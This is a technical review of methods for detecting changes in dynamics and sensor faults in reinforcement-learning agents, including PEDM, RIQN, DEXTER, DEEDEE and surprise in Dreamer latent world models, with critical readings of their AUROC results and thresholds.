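In HalfCheetah, the nearest-transition detector did as well as PEDM without learning any dynamics. A stumbling robot probably ends up in postures missing from the recorded data, so a simple distance is enough to detect the change.

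### Why the start of an episode looked like an anomaly

For disturbances of only 1%, several detectors scored far below chance.

| Disturbances of 1% | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Distance to the nearest recorded transitions | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| RIQN | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Recurrent network with actions as input | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
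| Gaussian density of the states | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Printed change in reward | 0% | 0% | −1% | −1% |

An AUROC of 0.27 means that nominal steps usually scored higher than disturbed ones. Haider and colleagues trace this to the start of the episode. In CartPole and Pusher, the robot first moves from its starting position to a stable one and then stays there. Few of the recorded states come from this opening movement, so a density method treats it as unusual. But the movement nearly always happens before the disturbance, so it counts as nominal, while most disturbed steps come from the stable phase that follows.

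The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a detector gives high scores in the first tenth of every episode and low scores afterwards, and the disturbance makes no difference. With a random onset, 19% of nominal steps fall in the opening phase but only 1% of disturbed steps do. The AUROC is then

$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 - 0.19) = 0.41 .$$

This is well above the AUROCs of 0.23 to 0.29 that the density and distance methods got in CartPole. If the AUROC pools the transitions of all 100 episodes, as the description suggests, a short opening phase can't fully explain these low values. The methods' scores probably kept falling afterwards. A score that fell steadily throughout the episode would give an AUROC of one sixth.

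PEDM's prediction error was also slightly higher at the start but otherwise stable, so its AUROC stayed near 0.5.

The same handicap applies to the severe disturbances, which makes PEDM's lead there look larger than it is. A disturbance of 1% is close to none, so the AUROC at 1% is a rough baseline for each detector. Between the 1% and severe disturbances in CartPole, PEDM rose from 0.55 to 0.96 and the nearest-transition detector rose nearly as much, from 0.29 to 0.65. The nearest-transition detector gained more in Pusher (0.37 compared with 0.27), and PEDM clearly gained more only in Reacher (0.43 compared with 0.21). Gains in AUROC aren't strictly comparable, since it gets harder to improve near 1, but these suggest that PEDM leads partly because the opening phase doesn't affect it. A matched-time comparison would remove the problem.

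### Is it acceptable to miss a harmless shift?

At 1%, PEDM did no better than chance. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so the learned model's errors must have hidden the change, at least when the detector processed one transition at a time.

Haider and colleagues consider these misses tolerable, arguing that nobody should expect an alarm if the policy performs as though nothing had happened. They also varied an external force on Reacher's arm to measure how detection improves as the force gets stronger. PEDM already detected the force well when the reward had dropped only slightly, so it could in principle give a warning before performance fell too far.

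The argument is reasonable for an alarm that hands control to a human, where each unnecessary alarm is a nuisance. It is weaker for maintenance, because a motor that has lost 1% of its strength today may have lost 30% by next month, and the operator would like to know early. Reward is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it includes only what the designer chose to count. A policy might maintain its reward by driving the motors harder, and a reward that ignores heat and wear would not reflect the damage.

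Haider and colleagues concede that the dynamics can in theory change drastically without any change in reward, and they leave such cases out. Yet CartPole is nearly such a case. The severe disturbances there cut the reward by only 2%, and PEDM's AUROC of 0.96 counts as its best result. Many of those alarms were unnecessary if shifts matter only when they affect reward, but the misses at 1% were real misses if the standard is the transition function. Haider and colleagues label the steps by the transition function but use the reward to excuse the failures, which makes the detector look better than it would under either standard alone.

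A year later, some of the same researchers compared several detectors in *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and Herd, 2024) and found it difficult in practice to separate harmless events from potentially unsafe ones. They also warned that standard evaluations can lead to misleading conclusions, depending on how the experimenter defines an unknown event.

### Which parts of the method mattered

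To find out how much the score contributes, Haider and colleagues kept the five networks and changed only the formula.

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the sampled predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Likelihood | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Tail probability | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Smallest sampled error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

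The variance score, which ignores the observed next state, was at chance in CartPole and Reacher. It did better in HalfCheetah and Pusher, presumably because the disturbances there pushed the robot into unfamiliar states. In CartPole, the states stayed familiar, so nothing caused the networks' predictions to differ, and the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.49.

The choice among scores that use the observed next state mattered much less. The smallest sampled error beat the likelihood by 0.01 in CartPole, which has 5 state variables, and by 0.09 in HalfCheetah, which has 23. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that sampling helps more as the number of variables grows. The trend is loose, since the gain was 0.02 with Reacher's 17 variables and 0.04 with Pusher's 20.

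They also tried the mean, median and maximum of the sampled errors. The minimum did best in the Reacher example they plot, and they report that it did best in all the other scenarios too. Another plot compares single networks with ensembles, and deterministic networks with probabilistic ones. The probabilistic ensemble did best, but the plot covers only HalfCheetah with an external force, so it is weak evidence that the extra networks are worth the extra computation.

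Thresholds were the weakest part of the method. The table gives the F1 score for three simple rules, all based on the scores from the five held-out episodes.

| Threshold | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean held-out score | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Highest held-out score | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 times the highest held-out score | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

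About half of the test transitions were disturbed, so a detector that raised an alarm at every step would be right half the time, miss nothing, and have an F1 score of 0.67. Three of the twelve values are lower.

The highest score worked well as a threshold in CartPole but poorly in HalfCheetah. If it let through almost no false alarms in HalfCheetah, the F1 score of 0.60 means the detector caught about 43% of disturbed steps, despite an AUROC of 0.93. Haider and colleagues attribute the poor result to the amount of data. HalfCheetah's episodes have 1,000 steps, compared with 200 in CartPole and 150 in the arm tasks, and a longer record contains higher peaks. Recording more data is therefore enough to make the rule stricter. A threshold set by rank, as in conformal calibration, doesn't have this flaw.

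### Sensor faults and the attempt to reproduce RIQN

Haider and colleagues also ran PEDM on the sensor faults from Danesh and Fern's RIQN benchmark. They took RIQN's results from the published paper because they could not reproduce them, and they don't say how much their own results differed.

That paper has two versions. The first, from July 2021, contains only sensor faults, and the averages that Haider and colleagues copied match the ones in it. They describe the benchmark as consisting solely of observation noise. That is fair for the first version but not for the later one, which adds wind, altered gravity and altered components. The table compares the AUROC for sensor faults.

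| Environment | PEDM, all four faults | PEDM, slow drift only | RIQN, first version | RIQN, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| CartPole | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LunarLander | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Ant | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Walker2D | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.74 (probably misprinted) |

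PEDM beats RIQN's results from the first version in three environments and loses in four, but it beats those from the later version in none, except possibly Walker2D. Yet both columns are for RIQN with five models, predicting one step ahead, on the same four kinds of sensor fault. The false-alarm rate also changed, from 2–5% in the first version to 7–17% in the later one. The published results vary so much between versions that it is hard to say what would count as a successful reproduction.

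The disturbances may also have differed in strength, so the comparison in the table is rough. In LunarLander, the average reward under sensor faults was 139 in Danesh and Fern's runs but 57 in Haider and colleagues' runs, although the nominal rewards were similar.

Of the sensor faults, PEDM is worst at detecting slow drift. Each step adds only a tiny error to the reading, so consecutive readings remain consistent with each other and the one-step prediction stays accurate. Haider and colleagues note that drift also affected the reward least.

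RIQN's poor scores on the changed dynamics, 0.42 to 0.67, should be interpreted with some caution for the same reasons. Danesh and Fern trained it on 10,000 nominal trajectories per environment, while the 2023 study trained its models on 45 episodes. RIQN is a recurrent network with a separate predictor for each variable, and it may have had too little data. It is also handicapped by not receiving the action.

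### The agent's own uncertainty as an alarm

An alternative that takes less computation is to measure the agent's own uncertainty, without a dynamics model. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested this approach in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using much larger physical changes than the other studies. In CartPole, they varied gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length and the motor force between a tenth and ten times the default. In Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole, the range was a twentieth to twenty times the default. They then tested the detectors on altered versions in which the trained agent failed.

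Their score is the spread of outputs, either across several separately trained agents or across repeated runs of one agent with parts of its network switched off at random. As with ensemble disagreement, changed physics can affect this spread only by leading the agent into unfamiliar states.

The method often worked in CartPole. With a pole four times the normal length, an ensemble of agents reached an AUROC of 0.993 in its best trial and averaged 0.883 over five trials. With ten times the normal gravity, the average was 0.772. The method largely failed in Pendulum. Averages were between 0.59 and 0.68 when gravity, mass or pole length was five times the default, and the ensemble averaged about 0.6 or less on the two changes reported for it.

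The main result tables list the best trial of five, which overstates how well the methods typically perform. In CartPole with eight times normal gravity, for instance, switching off random connections gave 0.992 in the best trial and 0.693 in the worst.

The sensor faults in this benchmark are corrupted images in the video game Pong. The ensemble's best scores ranged from 0.63 for pixelated images to 0.91 for motion blur. For added noise, the scores rose as the corruption got stronger. Images and physical states are too different for a direct comparison, but the Pendulum results show that even a fivefold change in physics can leave the agent's own uncertainty almost unchanged.

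Prashant and colleagues later drew on this benchmark and Danesh and Fern's to test their autoencoders, and report up to 17% better detection than earlier methods.

### A car with 10% more acceleration

A detector may be able to find a small change in dynamics by combining many steps. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, tried this in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their agent observes its speed and its distance to an obstacle, and decides every tenth of a second whether to brake or accelerate. An image network estimates this distance using the camera picture. CARLA applies the throttle with a delay, so the dynamics model needs a short history of distances, speeds and actions.

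One network predicts the next state, and a second network, trained on separate nominal data, predicts how large the error usually is. The detector averages the signed errors over the last $T$ steps and divides by the expected standard deviation of that average:

$$\tau = \frac{\bar D}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}} .$$

A car with a stronger engine is consistently faster than predicted, so the prediction errors have the same sign and don't cancel in the mean signed residual. The same statistic did much better than squared residuals for the sliding block.

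Gardille and Ahmad raised the car's acceleration by 10%, which sometimes made the agent hit the obstacle. The AUROC for detecting this change was 0.82. In a second test they changed the weather from clear midday to heavy rain at sunset. The car's dynamics stayed the same, but the image network overestimated the distance. This perception fault was easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.93.

Even a small change can be harmful, since 10% more acceleration caused collisions. The test became statistically significant only after more than 50 steps, or five seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres. The detector could therefore detect the stronger engine during ordinary driving but not during the emergency. The study is a two-page abstract with one scenario, no competing detector and no false-alarm rate at a working threshold, so the 0.82 figure is preliminary.

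### Noise that is correlated in time

PEDM judges each transition separately. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) set out to exploit this limitation in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in environments with noise that was independent from step to step. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise became correlated with its value one or two steps earlier, while its overall size stayed the same. Dirt on a camera lens has a similar effect, because it shifts every reading in the same direction.

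In their simplest test, the observation consists only of this noise. PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 and 0.50, as theory predicts. A model trained on independent noise learns to predict the average with the right spread. After the change, each value still comes from the same distribution, so the individual residuals look the same as before. Only their order has changed, which a score for single transitions ignores.

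Their alternative, DEXTER, keeps the last ten values of each state variable and computes hundreds of statistics from them, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. It repeatedly splits the nominal data at random, and treats a new point as unusual if few splits separate it from the rest. DEXTER has no dynamics model and doesn't use the actions.

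DEEDEE, the detector of Aljaafari and colleagues, has the same structure but only two statistics per variable. The abstract refers to an episode-wide mean, but the algorithm computes both from the last ten steps. They are the mean of the ten values and a measure of how close the latest value $x_{10}$ is to the nine before it:

$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right),$$

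where $s$ and $\sigma$ are scaling constants.

The table gives averages of the AUROCs in the two papers. The sensor version of the correlated noise corrupts only the readings, while the dynamics version alters the state itself before each transition. The last four rows use the disturbances from the PEDM study.

| Change | Task | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated sensor noise | CartPole | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
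| Correlated sensor noise | Reacher | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Correlated noise in the dynamics | CartPole | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Correlated noise in the dynamics | Reacher | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Severe physical disturbances | CartPole | 0.96 | 0.62 | not reported |
| Severe physical disturbances | Reacher | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Disturbances of 1% | CartPole | 0.65 | 0.75 | not reported |
| Disturbances of 1% | Reacher | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

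In both tasks, DEXTER and DEEDEE detected correlated noise less well in the dynamics than in the sensors. PEDM was weak on both kinds of noise, except that it reached 0.81 to 0.87 on Reacher's sensor noise when neighbouring values were correlated.

The ranking reverses for severe physical disturbances. A different research team obtained PEDM's averages of 0.96 and 0.89, which almost exactly match the original 0.96 and 0.90. This is the best evidence so far that the PEDM result is repeatable. The individual values also show a weakness that was not visible in the original averages. In Reacher, PEDM scored at least 0.95 on four of the severe disturbances but only 0.56 on altered body mass. Nasvytis and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps joint damping affects the arm's movement more than inertia does, so mass makes little difference.

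A high AUROC again did not guarantee a timely alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues combined both detectors with the cumulative sum method and set the threshold to give false alarms in 1% of nominal episodes. PEDM detected severe disturbances in CartPole within three steps. In Reacher, it took 192 steps, almost the whole episode, to detect a constant added to the action, despite an AUROC of 0.98. A few nominal episodes with unusually high totals may have raised the threshold.

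DEXTER's results for the 1% disturbances are hard to believe. Its AUROC was higher for the 1% version than for the severe version in nine of ten comparisons, and all ten values at 1% lie between 0.71 and 0.76, whatever the disturbance was. A detector that responds to a disturbance should do better when the disturbance is stronger. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that DEXTER needs a window of data, which would explain slow detection but not why weaker changes are easier to detect. More likely, DEXTER's score rises over an episode regardless of any disturbance, whereas scores fell in the PEDM study. Mittag and colleagues have since re-tested both detectors under stricter controls.

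### Can two statistics replace a learned model?

Aljaafari and colleagues wonder why DEEDEE detects correlated noise although neither of its statistics measures correlation. The mean reflects it indirectly. Averaging ten independent values cancels most of the noise and leaves a standard deviation of about 0.32 times the original. If the noise has a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring steps, the value that Nasvytis and colleagues use for illustration, the ten values drift together and hardly cancel. The mean then has a standard deviation of 0.92 times the original, nearly three times as large as with independent noise. A forest trained on the narrow range of nominal means will score many of the new means as unusual.

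There is a good case for using a simple detector for this kind of change. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The advertised 600-fold reduction is therefore relative to DEXTER, and the reduction relative to PEDM is about 110-fold. However, DEEDEE needs another 100 episodes to tune its scaling constant.

The broader claim that DEEDEE matches or surpasses current detectors doesn't hold for strong changes in dynamics. PEDM beat DEEDEE on four of the five severe disturbances in Reacher, for example by 0.98 to 0.65 for an external force. Aljaafari and colleagues tested correlated noise in CartPole but give no CartPole results for the physical disturbances, where PEDM had done best.

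Their results for the physical disturbances also contain signs of error. In 14 of the 30 comparisons across three detectors and two tasks, the AUROC is exactly the same for the 1% disturbance and the severe one. For altered body mass in Reacher, the printed values for DEXTER are 0.85 and 0.88, the same as in the Pusher columns, whereas Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73. Someone may have copied those two numbers into the wrong place. The identical scores could also be copying errors, or they could mean that the scores depend more on the time within the episode than on the disturbance. In either case, they are poor evidence that two statistics can replace a dynamics model for detecting changes in the physics.

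## Tests of latent world models when the state is partly hidden

A robot with only a camera receives thousands of pixels instead of a short list of joint angles and speeds, and the image leaves out important information, such as what is behind a closed door. A latent world model addresses both problems by compressing each image into a small internal state and keeping a memory of earlier images and actions. A detector can then measure surprise in the compressed state, but this score can produce false alarms and miss real changes.

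### Memory, prior and posterior

The Dreamer family of learning algorithms trains policies inside a recurrent latent world model. At each step, the model does the following:

1. It updates its memory $h_t$ using the previous memory, the previous latent state and the last action.
2. It predicts the new latent state $z_t$ from the memory alone. This distribution, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, is the prior.
3. When the new image $x_t$ arrives, an encoder revises the prediction. The result, $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, is the posterior.
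4. It draws a latent state from the posterior, which feeds into the memory at the next step.

A decoder can turn the latent state back into an image. The training loss penalises poor reconstructions and also any gap between the posterior and the prior, so the prior gets better at anticipating what the camera will show. Surprise is the size of this gap, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Writing $q$ for the posterior and $p$ for the prior,

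$$S_t = \sum_z q(z)\,\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)} .$$

Suppose a robot pushes a door, and the latent state has only three values.

| | Open | Half open | Closed | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Posterior if the door opens | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Posterior if the door stays shut | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The last row is $0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} = 1.40$.

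Real latent states are larger, and their values have no human-readable labels. DreamerV2's latent state has 32 variables with 32 classes each, and the total surprise is the sum over all of them. If the other 31 variables each contribute an ordinary 0.03 nats, they add about 0.9 nats of background, which makes the stuck door stand out less.

The comparison can also be made with a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models* (2023) predicts a robot's states several steps ahead under a given sequence of commands, then measures how much the observations change the predicted distribution.

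### High surprise with nothing wrong

Suppose a closed door hides one of two equally likely rooms. A perfect model gives each room a probability of 0.5. When the door opens, the image shows which room it is, and the posterior puts all its weight there. The surprise is

$$1 \cdot \ln\frac{1}{0.5} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}.$$

The physics hasn't changed, the model has made no mistake, and more training would not lower the score. With eight equally likely rooms, the surprise is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats, more than the stuck door caused.

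The door example contradicts a common reading of the score. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) treats the divergence between posterior and prior as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but the example has none because the model's odds are exactly right. The paper's argument uses Gaussian distributions and assumes that the prior and posterior variances are about equal, which reduces the divergence to $(\mu_q - \mu_p)^2 / 2\sigma_p^2$. An informative image breaks this assumption by making the posterior much narrower than the prior. If the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1 and the mean stays the same, the approximation gives zero, but the true divergence is 1.81 nats.

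Subtracting the entropy of the prior, which measures how much there was to find out, would correct for this. The excess is then zero in both the two-room and eight-room cases, and about 0.6 nats for the stuck door. The typicality test for likelihoods uses the same idea. None of the tests below make this correction.

### Low surprise with something wrong

The posterior also comes from the learned model, so it can be wrong too. An encoder learns to keep whatever information helped with the training images. If those images never contained lava, it may encode a patch of lava as floor. If the prior probability of floor is 0.95 and the posterior is 0.97, the surprise is only 0.005 nats, so the robot misses the change and keeps walking.

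Seo and colleagues found something like this with their simulated car, whose world model tended to map unfamiliar situations to familiar latent states. A detector based on the density of latent states in the training data classified 44% of unsafe states as safe. Including the action in the density reduced this to 13%.

A score for the whole image can miss a small anomaly even when the encoder makes no error. *KLIP* (2026) computes a divergence between prior and posterior for medical CT scans, and its scores did not separate normal scans from scans with small artificial stars. The scans are static images with no actions, so the result is only an analogy for a robot's camera.

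A change in physics may also be barely visible in a single frame. If a foot slides by less than a pixel, the image gives the encoder almost no information about the change.

### A bound in place of a threshold

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, wanted an alarm without a hand-set threshold. They argue that tuning a threshold requires some idea of what will go wrong. Their detector compares the surprise with a second quantity that the model can compute at the same step. Let $h_0$ be an empty memory. A transition counts as normal if

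$$KL[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)] \;\le\; KL[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)] - KL[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)] .$$

The left side is the surprise. The right side measures how much having the image without memory improves on having neither. If the right side is negative, the test raises an alarm however small the surprise is, because the surprise is a divergence and cannot be negative.

For the stuck door, suppose the empty memory gives each of the three values a probability of one third, and the image alone gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The right side is $0.46 - 0.04 = 0.42$ nats. The surprise of 1.40 exceeds it, so the detector raises an alarm. If the door opens as predicted and the image alone gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the right side stays near 0.46. The surprise of 0.03 is well below that, so the detector raises no alarm.

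The rule is easier to interpret when the image alone determines the latent state, because the last term is then zero. The alarm sounds when the memory predicted the outcome worse than an empty memory would have. For the two rooms behind the door, both sides equal 0.69 nats, so there is no alarm. If earlier clues had correctly made one room 60% likely, the other room would still appear in 40% of cases, each with a surprise of 0.92 nats, and the detector would flag them all as novel. Real latent states have many variables, and the memory should predict most of them well, which probably prevents many such false alarms.

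Zollicoffer and colleagues derive the bound by assuming that training has reduced the divergence between posterior and prior to zero, so the image adds nothing to what the memory already contains, and that the model can represent the true distributions exactly. Neither assumption holds for a door that hides a random room. They acknowledge that the bound is a useful approximation, not a guarantee, and that an ordinary observation may violate it. DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, is not trained to bring the divergence to zero. In the form given in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), its loss counts any divergence below 1 nat as 1, so reducing a surprise of 0.69 nats would not lower the loss.

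The lack of a setting is convenient, but it also means an operator cannot ask for fewer false alarms or faster detection.

### What the 2025 experiments found

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained DreamerV2 agents on camera images in three kinds of environment. The first was MiniGrid, a small grid world where the agent fetches a key and opens a door. The second was a set of four Atari games, and the third was a set of four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole, running on four legs, standing as a humanoid and walking on two legs. They then changed the environments, kept the policy fixed and recorded 300 episodes per change.

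They compared the bound with two baselines. RIQN, the recurrent quantile predictor, was trained on a million nominal transitions. PP-Mare decodes one image from the prior and one from the posterior and averages the absolute pixel differences. Unlike the bound, both baselines had thresholds tuned to the environments.

The bound's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. PP-Mare's was at most 1% in most of them, but 4% in the game Boxing and 3% in MiniGrid. RIQN's rate averaged 31% in the Atari games and 28% in the control tasks, and reached 52% in MiniGrid. Its designers built it for a modest number of state variables, so images may have put it at a disadvantage.

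The paper groups its results by environment, which mixes visual changes with changes to the physics. The table instead groups most of these results by what changed and gives the average AUROC for each group, counting a printed "≥ .99" as 0.99.

| What changed | Tests | Latent surprise | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look of the boxers or cars (Atari) | 4 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Noise in the camera image (control tasks) | 8 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
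| Size of a body part (control tasks) | 6 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Effects of actions (MiniGrid) | 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Gravity, a disabled arm, frozen cars (Atari) | 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Friction or joint damping (control tasks) | 8 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Mass of the pole (control tasks) | 2 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

Latent surprise worked best on changes that are easy to see. A longer thigh alters the physics, but it is also visible in the first frame. In MiniGrid, a door that won't open or a reversed action has an obvious result within one step. Changes in friction and damping are closer to the problem of a robot on a wet floor, and their average is only 0.76. Individual values range from 0.51 for damping in the four-legged robot, which is about chance, to at least 0.99 for high friction in the two-legged walker, whose gait probably changed visibly.

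The detection delays follow the same pattern. The bound detected all four altered Atari appearances immediately, and camera noise after about ten steps on average. Changes to friction and damping took about 44 steps to detect, and the damping changes in the four-legged robot took 90 and 113. In Boxing, the alarm came about 53 steps after the agent first tried to use its disabled arm.

RIQN was often faster in the control tasks, partly because it raised many false alarms, as it did in its original tests. Its false-alarm rate reached 68% in the pole-balancing task, where its delay for high joint damping was 1.7 steps, with an AUROC of 0.52.

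The AUROC values measure the surprise without the bound, so only the false-alarm rates and delays test the paper's main idea. By those measures, the bound works well for visible changes. For friction and damping, it raises few false alarms but takes a long time to detect the change.

How well the bound works also depends on the type of world model. In the game Freeway, a transformer-based model with an adapted version of the bound reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.88, compared with at least 0.98 for DreamerV2. Zollicoffer and colleagues link the transformer's slower detection to game states that were rare in its training. A diffusion-based model generates images directly and has no latent distributions suitable for the bound, so they tested it with PP-Mare instead and got an AUROC of about 0.98.

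### The back of the door

Another experiment shows how a gap in the training data can produce a false alarm. In MiniGrid, the agent always started on the left of the door and walked to a goal on the right. Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal and counted only transitions that involved it as novel. Reaching the goal no longer ended the episode, and the agent turned round and saw the open door from the other side. The detector most often raised its first alarm at this view, although the view had been possible before the goal was disabled.

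Its accuracy was 0.49. Training the agent from both sides of the map raised this to 0.91. RIQN's accuracy was 0.21. A policy that gets good at its task stops exploring, so its world model gets less and less data about everything off the usual route.

### Scores from latents, images and ensembles

PP-Mare compares two decoded images with each other and doesn't check either against the camera image. If the encoder drops an unfamiliar object, the object is missing from both. Similarly, the decoder produces a clean figure whether or not the camera image is noisy, which may be why PP-Mare detected camera noise so poorly, with an AUROC of 0.37 for strong noise in the humanoid task.

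Pixel averages also weight objects by area instead of importance. In a 64 by 64 pixel image, a ball that covers four pixels can change at most eight pixels when it moves, or 0.2% of the image. However, the image score raised alarms sooner than the bound on all four friction changes, after 2 to 17 steps compared with 6 to 60, though its tuned threshold may have helped.

Comparing a prediction with the real camera image can catch changes the encoder misses, and it shows where the error is. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* does this in the spacecraft-landing task with a DreamerV3 model that predicts 16 steps ahead. After a sideways push, the error map showed large errors both where the spacecraft was and where the model had expected it. Later the spacecraft drifted so far from familiar positions that it vanished from the predicted image.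 This is a single example without detection rates, and the paper recommends better measures of image similarity than raw pixel differences.

The table gives the result one would expect from three scores if each works as designed.

| Situation | Surprise | Error in reconstructing the camera image | Disagreement between latent predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door opens on one of two familiar rooms | 0.69 nats | Low | Low |
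| Familiar door stays shut when pushed | High | Low | Low |
| Encoder treats lava as floor | Near zero | High in a few pixels | Low |
| Unfamiliar action from a familiar view | Depends on the outcome | Low | High |

Seo and colleagues use this kind of disagreement score in their safety filter. They compared it with other scores on the simulated car, using the same calibration on whole trajectories.

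| Score | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with shared noise removed | 5% | 7% |
| Variance of the ensemble's predictions | 3% | 12% |
| Largest noise variance predicted by any network | 12% | 22% |
| Density of latent state and action | 13% | 2% |
| Density of latent state only | 44% | 1% |

In the simulated block-pulling task, the variance score led to slightly fewer failures than the disagreement score (18% versus 20%) but left more runs unfinished (28% versus 8%). Removing the shared noise therefore mainly prevented unnecessary interventions.

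*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) uses a separate autoencoder to check whether predicted latent states resemble the training data, so that a planner can avoid actions with unreliable predictions. Like ensemble disagreement, this check doesn't use the observed outcome, so it wouldn't detect that a familiar door is now stuck.

### Surprise in running systems

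A corrupted camera and a changed world both raise surprise but call for opposite responses. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* describes agents with several sensors in a driving simulator and in robot navigation tasks. Surprise rose with stronger artificial noise, so the agents look for the set of sensors that gives the lowest surprise and ignore the others. As sensors failed, this kept the agents' reward higher than the baselines' in most tests.

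This rule is sensible if the sensors are at fault. But if the car skids on ice, the working cameras' images will differ from the prediction and a frozen camera's may match it, so the rule could keep the frozen camera. The paper's results suggest this problem may occur, since performance fell almost steadily in every driving task when the fault was a delay that repeated old frames.

For agents with one sensor, the researchers switched to reconstruction error, computed with an empty memory. They rejected any image whose error was more than five standard deviations above the nominal average. Because this check ignores history, it can detect a strange image but not an ordinary image that appears at the wrong moment. Using it alongside surprise could help distinguish a dirty lens from a slippery road, but the tests measured reward, not how often either score identified the cause.

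Latent surprise at a single step may be too noisy to detect changes in physics. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) doubled gravity for a simulated walker controlled by a DreamerV3 agent that received state variables instead of images. Surprise on fresh transitions was "too weak and noisy to trigger reliably". Yang instead monitored the divergence term of the training loss, using the cumulative sum method and a baseline that moved with the agent's recent values. In three runs, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 simulator frames after the change, with no earlier false alarm.

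The detector read the loss once every 100 frames, so detection took only about two to ten readings. But the three runs started from the same trained agent. A moving baseline would also adjust to a gradual change, making it harder to detect. The method also requires the agent to keep training during operation, which many deployed robots don't do.

### Searching in the right directions

Some newer world models predict the next latent state as a single vector, without a prior and posterior. Surprise is then the squared distance between the predicted vector and the encoded image, and its scale is arbitrary. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) reports average errors under unchanged dynamics of 0.02 for a cube-handling task and 1.27 for a reaching task, and warns against comparing them because each model learned its own latent space. The warning also applies to *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable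 Representations* (2026), which tests two models on short clips from outdoor robots. Both models distinguish plausible clips from altered ones almost perfectly, so the paper compares them by the raw gap in surprise between the two kinds of clips, but a larger gap could partly reflect a larger scale.

A more basic problem is that most latent directions have nothing to do with the fault. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, studied faults that rotate, stretch or shrink a robot's commanded movements. They differentiate the frozen world model to find how its prediction would move under each such fault, and collect these directions in a matrix $J_t$. If $r_t$ is the latent residual and $\Sigma_t$ its nominal covariance, their score is

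$$s_t = J_t^{\top}\,\Sigma_t^{-1}\,r_t .$$

Each score has only four or six components, one for each kind of distortion, and keeps the sign of the error. The detector sums the scores over a window and then squares the result.

As a rough calculation of the benefit, suppose the latent state has 200 numbers and a fault shifts the prediction by one standard deviation of the noise in a single direction. Over 20 transitions, the plain squared residual adds up 4,000 noisy terms. The fault raises their average sum from 4,000 to 4,020, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56. With four known directions, the fault raises the average pooled score from 4 to 24, and the AUROC is about 0.98. This assumes that the model's errors are independent from step to step.

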